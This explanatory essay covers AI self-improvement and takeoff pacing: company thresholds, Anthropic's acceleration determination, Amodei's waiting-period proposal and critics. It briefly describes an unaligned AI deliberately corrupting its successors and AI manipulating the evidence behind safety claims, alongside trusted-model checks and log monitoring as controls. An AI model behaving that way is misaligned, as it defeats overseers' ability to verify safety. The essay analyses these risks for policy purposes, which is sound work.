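If AI makes capability research much faster, it might do the same for alignment research. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI hopes to build an AI researcher by March 2028 that would make progress on both "deep learning and alignment". The plan works best if there is a long period when AI can do useful research but is not yet capable enough to be dangerous.

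Suppose superintelligence is six years of research away at today's pace, and the alignment methods needed to keep it safe are ten years away. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, superintelligence arrives in about seven months and the methods in twelve. The gap shrinks from four years to less than five months, but the methods still come too late. For them to come first, AI would have to speed up alignment research at least 1.7 times as much as it speeds up capability research.

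Ord thinks self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, such as safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's efforts to understand what is happening. One reason to agree is that capability is easier to measure than safety. A laboratory can see whether a new training method raises test scores, but no test reliably shows whether a well-behaved model would keep behaving well if it had real power.

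Some safety work is easy to check, however. An attempt to get past a model's safeguards either works or fails, so AI can make millions of attempts and learn from the results. AI can also read far more records than people can. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Deciding what a safe superintelligence would look like is much less suited to automation. At OpenAI, AI agents now put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, but Help Net Security reports that they seldom do high-level planning.

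The AI doing alignment research may also be unsafe. Ord points out that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Anthropic warns that once AI can automate research, it may do much of the analysis behind a company's safety claims, so reviewers should consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence. Developers could have an older, more trusted model check the newer one's work. That seems sensible if the two are close in ability, but the older model will miss more as the difference grows, so this check also works better if takeoff happens in small steps.

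If AI can do good alignment research, a pause becomes more useful late in takeoff than early on. For example, if safety methods would need a four-year pause to catch up without AI's help, AI that made alignment research ten times as fast would shorten the pause to about five months, provided that alignment research continued while capability research stopped. But developers would have to stop when they had the most to lose by stopping, and they would be relying on alignment research that they might not be able to check.

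### Company thresholds for self-improvement

AI companies have included self-improvement in their safety rules for several years. In its first Preparedness Framework (2023), OpenAI warned that a burst of self-improvement might "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react", according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

Anthropic has a more precise threshold in version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The company can meet it in either of two ways:

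- **Replacement:** its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
- **Dramatic acceleration:** the company observes or expects AI's overall capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

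To meet the second condition, progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

Doubling the pace of progress means making two normal years of progress in one. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a year at double the pace has to deliver an 81-fold gain. Making each researcher twice as productive would not necessarily be enough.

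The replacement condition is close to the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher, a common starting point for takeoff. Anthropic could meet the acceleration condition before that point, while AI is still only assisting people.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's statements about acceleration changed in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October the company warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

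One day before that last filing, Anthropic published a system card (a safety report on a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is compatible with the filing because the policy lets Anthropic count acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it has observed. So Anthropic has crossed its threshold, but that doesn't mean it has a released model that can replace its researchers.

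Companies have a good reason to count expected acceleration: test scores show how well past research went, so waiting for them to establish a trend may delay action by months. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than test scores. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't name the future models, say how much acceleration it expected from them or give a date. Anthropic also redacted material from METR's report, including its forecasts for future models.

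The observed acceleration leaves more room for doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi, read her colleagues' later report on October and thought the company appeared to have crossed it.

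METR's central figures for October imply that, on one of the two baselines, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, slightly short of the policy's threshold of 2. METR's range is wide enough that the true figure could easily be above or below 2.

### What happens at the threshold

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's policy once committed the company to stop training if its AI reached a given threshold, unless it could be sure that the AI would be safe. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

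Anthropic now attaches a list of planned safeguards to the threshold. It intends to log its development work, fund ambitious security research, examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies and test its own safeguards more effectively than participants in its bug-bounty programmes can. It also intends to publish progress reports, with review by at least one outside expert.

Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. It says developers should be able to protect their models from theft by the best-resourced states, prevent even a chief executive from bypassing internal controls, and make a strong argument that their AI has no dangerous goals. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, because if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That worry is reasonable, but if every leading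 company said the same, no company's threshold would slow takeoff.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer for each of them would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, which OpenAI would recognise from either a superhuman research agent or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026, so the current wording may differ.

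A claim from November that OpenAI had rated a new model High for self-improvement remains unconfirmed. The rating would be unsurprising under the 2025 wording, since OpenAI had already said in September that it had an AI that could do research tasks lasting several days. But it would not mean the same thing as a crossed threshold at Anthropic, because OpenAI's High level is about how much a model helps researchers, while Anthropic's acceleration condition is about how fast its models improve. A company whose rate of progress had doubled could meet Anthropic's condition and still be far below the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level.

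### Proposals to pace takeoff

Rules that bind every leading developer would avoid one company having to stop alone. Ord lists several possible rules, including close monitoring, a requirement for meaningful human control, limits on how much capability may rise each month, mandatory pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on some approaches to self-improvement. Governments could impose such rules, or companies could adopt them together.

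Some of the people building the most advanced AI now call for restraint. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, asked for stronger safeguards and international coordination. In the same month he joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jack Clark and others in a paper titled *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

OpenAI holds that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. It admits that it doesn't know how to do this safely. Its plan for an automated researcher by 2028 doesn't strictly contradict its position, since people could still direct the research. But the more of the work AI does, the harder it becomes for people to understand what they are approving.

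The most detailed proposal comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In September he called on the leading companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on self-improvement.

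Amodei proposes a waiting period before developers use a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable successors, and compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic already waits 14 days, though it may use the model for safety research immediately. Amodei wants Congress to require all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

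The effect of such a rule depends on how fast takeoff is. The table shows how long one round of self-improvement would take, from one model to a successor it helped build.

| Length of a round with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days | 240 days | 270 days |
| 60 days | 74 days | 120 days | 150 days |
| 14 days | 28 days | 74 days | 104 days |

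A 90-day wait lengthens a six-month round by half but makes a two-week round more than seven times as long. The rule would therefore burden companies relatively little while progress was slow and restrain them most during an explosion. It would also set a minimum generation time for the loop, which Ord shows mathematically is enough to rule out infinite growth in a finite time.

But older models could go on doing capability research during the wait, so progress wouldn't stop. Companies could also train fewer models and make each a bigger advance over the last, which would reduce the number of waits and make it harder to learn from weaker systems. Limiting how much capability could rise each month would prevent that, but companies and regulators would have to agree on how to measure capability.

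The exemption for safety research is the most useful part of the rule if AI can do good alignment research. For up to 90 days, the newest model could work on safety but not on its successor, a small version of the late pause in the earlier example. But it is hard to decide what counts as safety research, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for instance, also makes it a better researcher.

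### Can anyone check a pause?

Anthropic also moved the start of training for its next base model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and alignment. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

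The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders saw neither the original start date nor the evidence that anyone moved it. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough and which work counts as safety research. The post accepts that the company probably moved something, since Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

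Outside assessors could answer part of this objection. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a trial, begun on 16 November, in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work inside the company to examine its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Assessors with such access could also check whether a company was observing a waiting period, if their agreement covered it. They would still need permission to publish what they found, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show how much a company may want to withhold.

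A voluntary delay also does little to slow other companies. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that one of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. If Google gains six weeks on Anthropic, the industry may still reach each milestone at almost the same time as it would have without the delay.

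Some critics think Amodei asks for far too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that careful work by developers makes today's AI safer, but considers even the best current practice badly inadequate for superintelligence. Anthropic hopes other companies will copy its good practices, but thezvi replies that they also copy its race towards superintelligence. Amodei describes his five principles as a minimum, so he and thezvi might agree on the first steps but disagree about whether they are anywhere near enough.

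### Preparing institutions in advance

Slowing takeoff gives institutions more time. The alternative is for them to do more of their work beforehand, as MacAskill and Moorhouse of the research group Forethought recommend in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and ask readers to imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast.

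On that schedule, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project starts. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have led to a course "filled with far more risks".

In reality, technology would speed up but people would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest a second comparison, in which technology develops at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Governments could still act, but they would understand less about each decision and make more mistakes.

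MacAskill and Moorhouse think advice from superintelligent AI might help governments a great deal, but that some problems will arrive before AI is both superintelligent and trustworthy. Some solutions also have to come early. For example, rival countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will lead, but a country that has already won has much less reason to agree.

Their proposals include spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, keeping advanced AI available to many parties, and building AI tools that help people reason and negotiate. They would also remove rules that needlessly stop governments from using AI, and begin work on laws covering digital minds and claims to resources in space.

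Some of these proposals depend more than others on takeoff being short. Better tools for government decisions would be useful even if takeoff took fifty years, but property rights on other planets need settling soon only if takeoff is short. Some of the proposals may also make pacing harder. If many companies in several countries have advanced AI, it is harder for a single group to use it to seize power, but more companies have to agree before anyone can slow down.

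### Does planning for takeoff do harm?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly and people to keep control, think that policies built around superintelligence could make things worse. For instance, restricting advanced AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power and leave society vulnerable to those developers' mistakes. They prefer making society more resilient, with stronger computer security and other defences that help whether or not takeoff happens.

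Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's proposal. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could stop it. He also expects the largest companies, which have many lawyers, to write the rules and use them to keep out new competitors.

The complaint about competition is weaker than the one about officials. A waiting period would apply to companies that advance the frontier, so it would mainly burden the leaders, and rivals could use the wait to catch up. A small company making video tools would be unaffected unless it tried to advance the frontier too. But lawmakers would have to define the frontier, and the leading companies would try to influence that definition.

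Concern about takeoff can also be a reason to spread power. MacAskill and Moorhouse put preventing an extreme concentration of power first on their list. Ord counts a winner-takes-all race among the dangers of self-improvement, because fast progress turns a lead of a few months into a much larger gap in capability. Leaving takeoff unregulated could therefore concentrate power too, in whichever company or country reached superintelligence first.

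Resilience is useful under either view, but it can't fully replace pacing. Hospitals and power companies need years to replace vulnerable software, and an intelligence explosion inside one company might give them only months. A 90-day wait between models would delay some useful products and achieve little else if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI spreads slowly, but defences that take ten years to build would come too late if they are wrong.

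Le Pogam's worry about officials applies most to the part of Amodei's plan that would let an agency extend the wait, since the agency could favour one company by delaying another. The same fixed wait for every developer would give officials much less power, but it would also leave them unable to act if a company found something alarming just before the wait ended.
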